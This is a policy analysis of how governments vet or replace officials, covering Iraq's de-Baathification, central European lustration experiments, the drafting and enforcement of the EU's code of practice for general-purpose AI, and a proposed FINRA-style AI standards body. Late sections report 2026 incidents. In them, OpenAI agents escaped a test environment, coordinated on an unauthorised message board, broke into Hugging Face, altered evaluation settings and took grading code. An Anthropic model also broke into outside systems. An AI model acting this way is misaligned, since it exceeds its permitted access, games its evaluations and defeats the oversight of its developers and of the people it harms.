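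The looting also made the purge less accurate. Many party records had burned, so the people applying the order often assumed that anyone in an important post held a high party rank.

The order's effects on hospitals are especially hard to separate from those of other causes. Saddam Hussein had cut health spending by 90% during the 1990s, and hospitals were closed when Baghdad fell. Bremer says that all of them had reopened by October 2003, which counts against a general collapse but doesn't show how well they worked without their former managers. Keeping incumbents also caused problems. In early May 2003, doctors in Baghdad protested when the Americans put a senior official of the old health ministry in charge of it. He resigned after refusing to denounce the party.

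A separate order of 23 May, the Coalition Provisional Authority's *Dissolution of Entities*, disbanded the army and the intelligence services. Bremer argues that the army's roughly 300,000 conscripts had already gone home. He admits that he should have announced payments to former soldiers at the same time, because protests by former officers stopped as soon as he did so in mid-June. Those protests resulted from the army order, not the party purge. Responsibility for the later insurgency is much harder to divide, because the two orders came a week apart and both angered many Sunni Arabs, who had dominated the officer corps and the party's top ranks.

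### The case for the purge

Supporters of the order feared that the old regime would return. The Baathists had first come to power through a small conspiracy that infiltrated state institutions, and Saddam Hussein was still in hiding. Kurds and Shia Arabs, whom the regime had persecuted most, made up about 80% of the population. Bremer says that Kurdish leaders threatened to secede if the Americans rebuilt the old army. A new government full of senior Baathists might have been just as hard for these groups to accept.

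Bremer also calls the order lenient, because senior members could still work in the private sector and he allowed "scores of exceptions". But the state provided most good jobs, and the exceptions were few compared with the tens of thousands of people dismissed. RAND argued that the 10,000 early departures were fewer than the senior jobs that normally change hands with a new American administration. However, a new president makes only about 4,000 political appointments and has months to prepare them.

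Bremer most regrets letting Iraqi politicians carry out the policy. In December 2003, he told his staff to end all involvement in the process (Coalition Provisional Authority, *De-Ba'athification*, 2003). Ahmad Chalabi, a formerly exiled politician who had long wanted a wide purge, led the commission that took over and could now decide which of his potential rivals were fit for office. Bremer later thought a panel of Iraqi judges would have been wiser. He is probably right, but judges would still have had to apply a rule based on rank.

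The rule itself covered too many ranks of the party. The Iraq Inquiry concluded that limiting it to the top three could have been far less damaging. If the Iraqi official's figures are roughly right, that limit would have spared about 80% of the senior members affected, because they belonged to the fourth rank.

### Attempts to bring people back

The occupation authority tried to speed up teachers' appeals in 2004. The Iraq Inquiry cites reports that community groups blocked appeals and that universities had already filled some of the vacant posts. Reinstated teachers also had to compete with about 6,000 colleagues whom Saddam Hussein had dismissed for political reasons and who had at least as good a claim to the jobs.

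In 2008 parliament passed the Accountability and Justice Law. It let most people of the fourth rank return to work and gave pensions to many above them, but kept former members out of some sensitive institutions. ICTJ's *A Bitter Legacy* (2013) found that these reforms had not taken full effect by 2012. The commission survived under a new name and disqualified several leading Sunni candidates before the 2010 election. This power gave politicians a reason to keep the commission that had little to do with the quality of the civil service.

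### Three kinds of lustration

Lustration is the vetting of officials for ties to the old regime. In central Europe it mainly concerned people who had worked for the communist secret police or informed for it. David (2011), in *Lustration and Transitional Justice*, compares three systems:

- Czechoslovakia passed a law in 1991, which the Czech Republic kept, that barred former agents, informers and some party officials from senior public posts.
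- Hungary exposed them instead. From 1994, judges checked senior officials' pasts and published what they found if the official refused to resign.
- Poland asked for confessions. Under a law of 1997, officials had to declare whether they had collaborated. Those who admitted it could keep their posts, while those who lied faced a ten-year ban.

None of the systems worked exactly as designed. Some Czech officials got around the ban, for example, and Hungary's system had long been inactive when David studied it.

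Scholars disagreed about how laws on former officials would affect trust in government. Supporters of dismissal expected it to show that the state had broken with the old regime. Critics answered that mass dismissals looked like the purges communist governments had used against their enemies. Confession by former officials might reconcile people, or it might merely humiliate those who confessed.

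### David's experiments

The three countries differ in many other ways, so simply comparing them could not settle the argument. David therefore told people within each country different versions of the same story. In May and June 2007, polling firms interviewed nationally representative samples of 1,013 people in the Czech Republic (a 48% response rate), 1,033 in Hungary (60%) and 1,004 in Poland (26%).

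Everyone heard about an expert, named Mr Novak or given a similarly common local surname, who had secretly reported on his colleagues under communism and had recently taken a job in a government ministry. The rest of the story varied at random. The ministry dismissed him or kept him, he confessed or denied what he had done, and the details of his past, including his cover name as an informer, were published or stayed secret. David also varied whether the confession or the publication came first, which made 16 versions.

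Respondents then said whether they trusted the ministry and whether they expected it to work efficiently, obey the law and be loyal to democracy. The four answers, each scored from 0 to 4, add up to a trust scale from 0 to 16, where 8 is neutral. The table shows how many points each treatment added to average trust, compared with its opposite.

| Country | Its own system | Dismissal | Confession | Exposure |
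|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech Republic | Dismissal | 3.83 | 1.17 | 0.64 |
| Hungary | Exposure | 3.02 | 1.05 | 0.13 |
| Poland | Confession | 1.81 | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| All three | | 2.87 | 0.95 | 0.29 |

Dismissal had the largest effect in all three countries, including Hungary, where dismissals had been very rare. The effects of exposure were small enough to be due to chance in all three. Confession had a clear effect in the Czech Republic and Hungary, but its effect was uncertain in Poland, the only country of the three with a system built on confession. David suggests that Poles may set a higher standard for a sincere confession. In the Polish sample, confession worked better when Novak's past was not already public.

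Because the regime's former sympathisers might resent the dismissal, David asked respondents, before they heard how the story ended, whether Novak deserved condemnation, punishment, forgiveness or forgetting. Controlling for their answers barely changed the effect of dismissal.

The experiment is limited because Novak was imaginary and respondents reacted within minutes. Between 17% and 21% of them wrongly recalled whether he had confessed, been exposed or lost his job, which probably made the measured effects smaller. The story also involved only one official, so it cannot show how people would react if a ministry dismissed half its managers and then stopped paying pensions on time.

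### What a confession can recover

Confession added about a third as much trust as dismissal in each country. Assuming the two effects simply add up, trust in the ministry would be about 5.3 if Novak denied his past and kept his job, 6.2 if he confessed and kept it, and 8.1 if he denied his past and the ministry dismissed him. Keeping him after a confession would therefore still leave trust well below neutral. Once David allows for respondents' views of Novak and his motives, confession adds about a quarter as much trust as dismissal.

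A ministry that badly needs Novak's knowledge might accept that. If it keeps him, it would do better to obtain a confession than to publish his file, since exposure added almost nothing. *Lustration systems and trust* (2012), which reports an experiment in the same three countries, found that exposure also reduced trust in the officials themselves, whereas confession increased it. David thinks a confession works partly by reducing hostility towards the person, which makes the government easier to trust.

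Evidence from outside the experiments also suggests that exposure does little. Justice in Conflict's *Lustration of Informers to Promote Trust* (2024) finds that opening the files changed the civil service and public trust less than predicted. Many collaborators stayed in positions of trust, and voters kept electing some of them. Having a file did not always mean a person lacked integrity. For example, Lech Wałęsa, who led the opposition to communism in Poland and became president in 1990, had one.

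### Whether the ministries worked worse

David measured trust, using a scale that included people's expectations of efficiency, but did not measure actual performance. So the experiments cannot show whether a ministry worked better or worse without its tainted officials.

The most detailed evidence on performance comes from the International Center for Transitional Justice. Its researchers did fieldwork in Iraq between 2003 and 2009, had access to the de-Baathification commission's staff and materials, and looked closely at the Ministry of Finance from 2003 to 2006. They concluded that the purge was incoherent and contributed to severe instability in the government and the army. They could show how a dismissal led to a vacant post or a dispute, but not how much of the damage the purge caused, because no similar ministry escaped both the purge and the war. Studies of staff turnover in ordinary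 government allow cleaner comparisons but usually cover much smaller dismissals.

### What applies to technical regulators

The main argument for a wide purge in Iraq does not apply to a failed regulator, because bank supervisors and reactor inspectors cannot stage a coup. Dismissing them also does not threaten a whole religious or ethnic community's place in the state. A government that replaces one agency can also keep the old staff working while it decides whom to retain, as Britain did with the FSA.

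David's figures don't transfer directly either. Novak's offence had nothing to do with his expertise, so the ministry lost a competent employee when it dismissed him. At a failed regulator, the officials' expert judgement may be what went wrong, and replacing them could improve competence as well as trust. The public may also judge an honest mistake less harshly than spying on colleagues. In David's surveys, people who thought Novak had acted from self-interest trusted the ministry less than those who thought he had acted from belief. By analogy, an inspector who took gifts from a company would damage trust more than one who sincerely shared its view of the risks. But David did not vary the motive at random, so the survey result is only a correlation.

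Choosing whom to dismiss by rank is also a problem at regulators, though a smaller one. People often sought a high rank in the Baath Party only for a better salary. In a regulator, senior managers set the priorities that their staff follow, so rank is a better guide to responsibility. That is a reason to replace the leaders first, as Iceland did at its central bank and financial supervisor, but not to dismiss front-line staff such as the examiners who had recorded Washington Mutual's faults.

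Iraq's experience also suggests counting how many people a rule will remove before adopting it, and not letting anyone who would gain from the vacancies decide who is dismissed. In a technical field, that would exclude the incumbents' competitors as well as politicians. ICTJ recommends judging individuals by their conduct, under a procedure with a fixed end date.

Officials who stay could also publicly admit their mistakes, ideally before an inquiry finds them. The FSA admitted its mistakes more readily over Northern Rock than over RBS. If David's Polish result holds for regulators, an admission is worth more if it comes before the facts are public.

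## The European code of practice for general-purpose AI

When the European Union began to regulate general-purpose AI (models that can do many different tasks), it had not suffered an AI disaster and had nobody to dismiss. The developers were the incumbents because they had built the models and knew the most about them. Independent experts drafted the EU's code of practice, developers and many others commented, and public officials approved the result. Developers had no vote, but they could refuse to sign the code because it was voluntary.

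### The expert group of 2018 and its lost red lines

The European Commission, the EU's executive, had let companies help draft earlier ethics guidelines for AI. In 2018 it appointed a 52-member High-Level Expert Group on AI to write them. Companies and business associations held a large share of the seats, and the members included employees of Google, IBM and Bosch. Most of the others came from universities, consumer groups, trade unions and digital-rights organisations. The chairman, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, was a former president of Nokia. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member, counted only four ethicists in the group.

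According to AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*, Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, were responsible for defining what nobody in Europe should ever do with AI. Their proposals included bans on autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. In *Ethics washing made in Europe*, Metzinger recalls that Ala-Pietilä asked him to give up the word "non-negotiable". Industry representatives, and other members who wanted a more positive document, then insisted on removing the term "red lines" altogether. Metzinger (2019) called the guidelines "strongly industry-dominated" in *AI at the service of society*, slides for a European Parliament event.

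Metzinger's account is not neutral, because he had lost the argument, but even he doesn't say that industry acted alone, and he thought the guidelines were the best in the world on their subject. In June 2019, two months after publishing them, the same group recommended a ban on mass scoring of individuals, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 prohibited social scoring. The ban on autonomous weapons did not return, because the act does not cover military uses. Industry members had weakened the voluntary guidelines, but legislators later restored part of what was lost.

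Membership did not guarantee influence with the Commission either. In 2020 Metzinger and another ethicist from the group, Mark Coeckelbergh, complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts.

### What the code is for

Under the AI Act, every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms linked to those models' capabilities. As adopted in 2024, the act presumed that a model was in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

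The act sets out these duties only briefly, and the code explains how to carry them out. A company that signs can demonstrate compliance by following the code. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, this will mean less paperwork and more legal certainty. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties but must show compliance another way. The code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all developers, while the chapter on safety and security applies only to the few with the most advanced models.

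### Independent drafters and a thousand participants

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, chose 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs in September 2024. The computer scientist Nuria Oliver and her fellow chairs wrote in the code's first draft that the selection criteria included independence and a diversity of countries and genders. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, led the work on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, led the work on how companies govern risk internally.

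COMMUNIA's *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024) lists the subjects of the four working groups. One covered transparency and copyright. The other three covered systemic risk: identifying and assessing it, reducing it by technical means, and reducing it through company governance. The European Commission's *Third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* reports about 1,000 participants, including representatives of member states and observers from outside Europe. They could attend meetings and comment in writing on each draft. The chairs received 354 submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second, according to the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

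The timetable left little time to use the comments. Participants had until 28 November 2024 to respond to the first draft, and the second appeared three weeks later. In the *Second draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs acknowledged that they had concentrated on clarifications, essential details and proportionality because time was short. The next comments were due on 15 January, just after the Christmas holidays.

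Model developers also had separate workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs. The AI Act allowed the AI Office to invite developers to help draw up the code, and made everyone else's participation optional. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain therefore described the arrangement as a possible compromise, in which civil society gained a place that the law had not guaranteed and developers gained direct access.

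### How discrimination left the mandatory list

The list of systemic risks was the most disputed part of the safety chapter, because developers have to assess every risk on it. The treatment of large-scale discrimination changed with almost every draft.

| Version | Treatment of large-scale discrimination |
|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | On the list of systemic risks |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Still on the mandatory list, but with a new, optional list below it |
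| Third draft, March 2025 | On the optional list |
| Final code, July 2025 | Not on the mandatory list, but an example of a risk that developers must consider when they look for others |

Between the second and third drafts, Google and Microsoft sent papers to member states arguing that assessing the risk of discrimination should be optional. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and its German counterpart LobbyControl, found that the two companies had used identical wording. The groups take this as a sign of close coordination. Both companies could also have copied from a trade association, which would be a more routine form of lobbying.

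The legal argument for the change rested on the act's definition of a systemic risk as one that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. Discrimination arguably does not depend on those capabilities, since a bank can discriminate with a simple credit-scoring program. But thousands of employers may use the same advanced model to sort job applications, and would then all repeat its bias. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the Center for Democracy and Technology, argued that the drafters had read the definition too narrowly, because the act's preamble mentions discrimination and harm to privacy as examples of such risks.

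Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the act objected too. ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reports that they urged Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, to reject the code if necessary.

This evidence is strong on two points of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture and weak on the third. The preamble describes the public interest in reasonably specific terms, and companies deliberately lobbied for a change that the drafters then made. But the lobbying may not have caused the change. Several of the drafters specialised in extreme risks, and may have wanted a short list that kept developers' attention on catastrophes.

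The final code's mandatory list covers four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also follow a set procedure to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. This restored part of what the third draft had removed. But the developer still makes the first judgement about whether a risk counts, which Dinah van der Geest of the rights organisation Article 19 had objected to in the third draft.

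The copyright rules also changed unevenly between drafts. The second draft told developers to carry out "copyright due diligence" on datasets they obtained from others. The third asked only for "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about those datasets, and the final code dropped the measure. The third draft also replaced a prohibition on infringing uses of a model with a requirement to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output. The final code again made developers prohibit such uses in their terms of service, so the last round of drafting did not favour the companies on every point.

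### The complaint about privileged access

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl based their complaint on lobbying papers and on interviews with participants, many of them anonymous. Fifteen American companies, nearly half of those on the reported list, received invitations to the developers' workshops. They included Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. About 350 other organisations could not attend and, according to the groups' sources, never saw the minutes they had been promised.

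Participants could speak in the general meetings only if they had booked a slot in advance. They submitted questions through an online tool and voted for each other's, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. A writers' representative could not get a list of participants, so she noted down names from the screen to find possible allies. Civil society organisations got their own workshop only after the third draft. According to van der Geest, officials told them at that point that only minor changes were still possible.

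The Commission rejected the complaint. Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, quotes its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, as saying that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that everyone had used the same channels. The second claim is hard to accept, since the Commission had offered developers "dedicated workshops" when it announced the third draft. In that draft, the chairs had also openly listed the developers' workshops among the ways they had gathered views. They described themselves as trying to make the process as transparent and accessible as possible, but they made that statement about seven weeks before the complaint and did not address unequal access in it.

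A better defence is that the drafters had to know what developers could do, and could not have learned this from an online meeting of 1,000 people. That justifies technical meetings with developers, but not closing the meetings to everyone else. Trade secrets, the usual reason for closing them, are also a weak reason here, because each company's competitors attended. In Krishna and Morgan's model of expert advice, experts with opposite biases are most useful when they can answer each other. This suggests that the drafters lost useful advice by closing the meetings, since rights groups could not answer claims they had not heard.

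The campaigners also objected to the three consultants that helped the AI Office run the process. Wavestone won a Microsoft partner award while doing this work. Intellera belonged to Accenture, which sells AI services together with several of the developers. The think tank CEPS had large technology companies among its paying members. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reports that the two groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted, thought the ties were legal but possibly a political problem. The consultants mostly handled meetings and communications, though insiders said they also summarised written comments for the drafters. The campaigners did not present an example of a biased summary, though one could matter a great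 deal when hundreds of submissions arrive within weeks of a deadline.

Access narrowed again near the end. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access while the chairs were finishing the text. By then Reporters Without Borders had walked out. Other critics stayed because they feared the code would be weaker without them, even though their presence helped make the process look legitimate. The critics' dissatisfaction is good evidence of lost throughput legitimacy among organised participants, but weak evidence about the wider public, most of whom had probably never heard of the code.

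### The complaint that the code went too far

Companies made nearly the opposite complaint. In January 2025 Google told the Commission that other participants heavily outweighed model developers. Developers were heavily outnumbered, but Google's complaint left out the separate workshops. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach", and Google and Microsoft argued that it went beyond the AI Act. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, warned of "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules". The US mission to the EU also sent a letter opposing the code.

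The Commission was receptive to this argument for reasons of its own. It had made European competitiveness a priority, and in February 2025 Virkkunen promised that the code would not add any burden. British ministers had told the FSA much the same thing before 2008. Given this promise, the developers might have won many of their concessions even if every meeting had been open to everyone.

The developers also had bargaining power. As one civil society representative pointed out to the campaigners, a code that no important developer signed would have been useless, so the drafters had to keep the companies interested. Iceland's parliament had similar power over a constitution that its members had no part in writing. Developers could refuse to sign because legislators had chosen in 2023 to make the code voluntary, and equal access to meetings would not have changed that.

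### Who signed

The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline. The Commission and a board of member states then approved it as an adequate way to show compliance. The Commission lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The list does not include any Chinese developers or Apple, although Apple was reportedly listed for the developers' workshops.

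Meta refused to sign the code, saying it created legal uncertainty and included measures that went beyond the act, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*, a page by one of the participants. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the act's requirements on transparency and copyright. This fits the campaigners' finding that companies resisted the copyright rules more strongly than the safety rules.

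Google signed the code but still worried, in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, that the act and the code would slow down AI in Europe. It thought the final version came closer to Europe's economic goals than the first. Google had no reason to help the campaigners, so its view supports their claim that the text had moved in the companies' direction.

The signatures are weaker evidence about whether the code was too strict or too weak. Most leading Western developers evidently found it tolerable, which counts against the more alarming predictions about its strictness. Meta refused to sign, which it would have had little reason to do if the code demanded nothing. Companies also had to consider the benefits of signing and the closer scrutiny they would face if they didn't, so a signature does not show that a company approved of the rules.

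The developers that signed the code set up a task force, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply it consistently. Its members are companies, so the organisations that complained about unequal access to the drafting have no equivalent place in discussions of what the code means in practice.

### What the EU has delayed

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 as part of a package of simplifications. The European Parliament approved the changes in June, according to its *AI Act* (2026). ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* describes how the changes postponed some duties, simplified compliance for smaller organisations and extended the act's bans to sexual deepfakes made without consent. Most rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring, now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. The act will take full effect in 2028, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by the Parliament's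 research service, EPRS.

Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, points out that the delay did not extend to the powers over general-purpose models. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026 as planned. If the largest developers wanted to delay enforcement against themselves, they did not succeed.

Another dispute is whether the code requires less than the act. The act requires developers to keep information on the energy their models consume, but the code allegedly exempts them in some circumstances. Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* reports that the Ombudswoman opened an inquiry in February 2026, after a complaint from a member of the European Parliament. If the complaint is right, a company could follow the code and still not comply with the act.

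### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can now demand information, test models, restrict their sale in the EU and impose fines. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. An implementing regulation, available from the Future of Life Institute as *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, sets out how developers must open their models to inspection and how the Commission appoints independent experts to help.

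The AI Office has few staff for this work. Earlier in 2026, about 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

The office can also draw on outside scientists. The European Commission's *AI scientific panel* lists members who mostly work at universities, serve renewable two-year terms and declare their interests publicly. The panel gives the Commission technical advice that does not come from developers, which the Commission will need to judge what developers tell it.

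On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, which Mätzler wrote as a representative of developers, describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Virkkunen said the Commission had asked only some developers of the most advanced models about security and how they monitor use after release, because it was already in close contact with others. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright.

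Virkkunen also wanted to know how much access developers give to outside evaluators. The code generally requires developers to have independent evaluators test their most advanced models. It makes exceptions for models similar to one already shown to be safe, and for developers who search properly but find no qualified evaluator. The second exception could become a large loophole while qualified evaluators are scarce. The AI Office has held a workshop on which evaluators should count as qualified and independent (European Commission, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*). It has since sought advice on "embedded" evaluations (European Commission, *Call for participants*).

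Two incidents in the summer of 2026 were the first serious failures for the EU to investigate. OpenAI's agents, models that act on their own, escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. An Anthropic model reached the internet during testing and entered the systems of three organisations. Both companies had signed the code, which had listed loss of control as a systemic risk since its first draft. The drafters had identified the danger correctly, but signing had not prevented it. The incidents became public before the Commission could punish a breach, so they are a poor test of whether enforcement would have made the companies more careful.

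Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

Lawyers disagree about whether the act applies, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. The code's safety chapter covers a model's whole life, including its development before release. Companies may have had this kind of measure in mind when they complained that the code went beyond the act. After the summer's events it looks like a sensible addition, but the Commission can fine companies only for breaking the law.

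Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could begin in December 2026 or be delayed until January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents might count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. On 4 December a Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was still assessing the two companies' replies.

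## The American plan for an industry-funded AI standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up their own standards body in the United States, whereas in Europe developers commented on a code that independent experts had drafted. The companies took the idea from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a regulator that brokers pay for and help to govern. A government agency oversees FINRA, but no agency would oversee the AI companies' body at first.

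### The Hugging Face break-in

Critics accuse developers of building models they can't reliably control. In the best-known example, from July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when some of them broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how OpenAI scored the test, not to steal the answers.

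The agents also reached OpenAI's own systems. According to the company's account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), on 19 July five agents built on the work of others to run commands on its research computers. They changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". On 16 November California sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

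The idea of a FINRA for AI is older than the break-in. Some versions of the plan concentrate on checking models shortly before release, but the agents did their damage during a test inside the company.

### From a proposal to the companies' plan

In April 2026, Mark Thomas, a Harvard Law School graduate who has held executive roles at technology startups, proposed a federally supervised self-regulatory organisation (SRO) for AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a framework for federal regulation in June (Thomas, 2026, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*). Google adopted the FINRA structure and called its version a "FARO".

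The companies had a practical reason to want a formal system. Anthropic released its model Fable 5 but had to switch it off because the Commerce Department had placed the model under export controls. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. The government lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations, which gave developers little idea what it would demand next time.

On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a personal essay calling for an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight. Three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The plan would create an independent regulator for frontier AI that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA.

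The government's plan stalled. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, advised President Trump against the idea. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) says the plan was delayed because a draft executive order won too little support inside the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* (李), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, also blames public opposition from Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. It adds that the White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved.

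The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies were in talks before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called in September for developers to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September and said the idea came from Hassabis, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information reported that the plan was to start without government oversight.

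The body's tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release and reporting safety incidents, certify outside auditors, and spell out how companies should carry out safety promises they had already made. The working group had not decided whether the body should also test models itself. Some members thought the government's testers, at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department, had too few resources for the job.

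李 lists several people the group had discussed as possible leaders, some of whom nobody had yet approached. They included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state; Sriram Krishnan, who had advised the Trump administration on AI policy; and Arati Prabhakar, who had run the White House science office under President Biden. Among the possible scientific advisers were METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. These names suggest that the companies wanted people politicians and safety researchers would respect. But the foundation controls OpenAI, so Christiano's seat on its board would make it hard to call him independent of the industry.

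The companies do not appear to have launched the body by early December, though they had given themselves until early 2027. Meanwhile, they have made separate voluntary commitments to the White House, including a promise to hire outside auditors. Stan notes that the auditors have no binding deadline for finishing their work. Meta and Nvidia, whose leaders opposed the proposed regulator, also accepted those commitments.

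### How FINRA works

Almost every firm that trades securities for the American public must join FINRA, which has more than 3,000 members and is funded by their fees. FINRA writes rules on matters such as how brokers advertise and what they must know about customers before recommending an investment. It also inspects firms, fines them and can bar individual brokers from the industry.

The SEC must approve most of FINRA's new rules and can add to or delete existing ones. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. Congress has set up similar bodies for futures trading, horse racing and the reliability of the electricity grid.

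FINRA's board has 12 independent ("public") governors and 10 industry governors. Independent governors cannot have a material business relationship with a member firm, while industry governors must have a current or recent link to one. Member firms elect most of the industry governors, with separate seats for small, medium-sized and large firms. Even if all the industry governors vote together, they need two independent governors to win.

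### FINRA's record

Two enormous frauds came to light shortly after FINRA took its present form in 2007. Bernard Madoff and Allen Stanford each controlled a member firm and ran a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money. In 2009, a committee of FINRA's board reported that FINRA's predecessor had received credible warnings about Stanford from at least five sources. Madoff had once sat on the predecessor's board, so people could easily suspect that insiders had protected him.

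The SEC did no better, although the industry has no seats on it. Its inspector general found that it had received detailed complaints about Madoff from 1992 onwards, and that one of its offices had suspected Stanford since 1997. Industry governors therefore can't be the only reason FINRA failed.

FINRA can afford frequent inspections. The SEC directly supervises investment advisers, who have no equivalent of FINRA, and in 2011 its staff calculated that an adviser could expect an inspection less than once every 11 years. Brokers faced inspections far more often, because members' fees pay for FINRA's examiners. This supports the argument that industry funding can increase competence, although frequent inspections can still miss fraud.

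Punishment has been less effective. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) used FINRA's public records to follow people who work for brokerage firms. About 7% had a record of misconduct. Roughly half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44% of those who did found another job in the industry within a year. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit misconduct. FINRA deserves some credit for publishing the records that made the study possible, but publishing them did not keep repeat offenders out of the industry.

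It is hard to say whether a government agency would have controlled brokers better, because nearly all of them belong to FINRA and there is no good comparison group.

### Thomas's design

Thomas would require every company with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to join the SRO. Only a handful of models on the market exceed this threshold, which is ten times the one in the EU's AI Act. Training scale is a crude measure of what a model can do, so the supervisor would update the threshold and eventually replace it with a test of capability. The supervisor could also designate companies that had structured themselves to avoid the rules. Thomas would not let the SRO decide who must join, because existing members could set the criteria to suit themselves.

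Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three, and all would serve staggered terms of more than four years. The member companies would jointly elect the industry governors. Giving each company a permanent seat would let it push for rules that hurt its rivals, and would make the board too large once the independent governors joined. Thomas accepts that founding companies may need their own seats at first. In that case, the law would require elections once membership reached a set size.

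A committee with an independent majority would nominate new independent governors. Each nominee would need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independent governors, voting separately. The supervisor could veto the winners. The first independent governors can't be chosen this way, so Congress would either name them in the law or create a selection committee that included industry, civil society, politicians and the supervisor.

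Approval by both groups should produce governors whom the industry respects, but it also gives the industry a veto over the people meant to restrain it. On a board like FINRA's, five of the ten industry governors could block any candidate. If they blocked replacements for three departing independent governors, industry governors would outnumber independent ones ten to nine. Thomas gives no rule for such a deadlock. The law could let independent governors serve until their successors are approved, or let the supervisor fill a seat that stays empty for too long.

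The SRO's technical staff would draft rules, with help from company employees on secondment. The rules would take effect only if the board and then the supervisor approved them. Left alone, an SRO might write one adequate set of rules and then stop. The supervisor could therefore request a rule on a given subject by a deadline, and write its own if the SRO's response was inadequate. Thomas's plan combines two existing powers. The agency that oversees the electricity grid can order its SRO to propose a standard but can't penalize it for a poor one, while the SEC can rewrite an SRO's rules.

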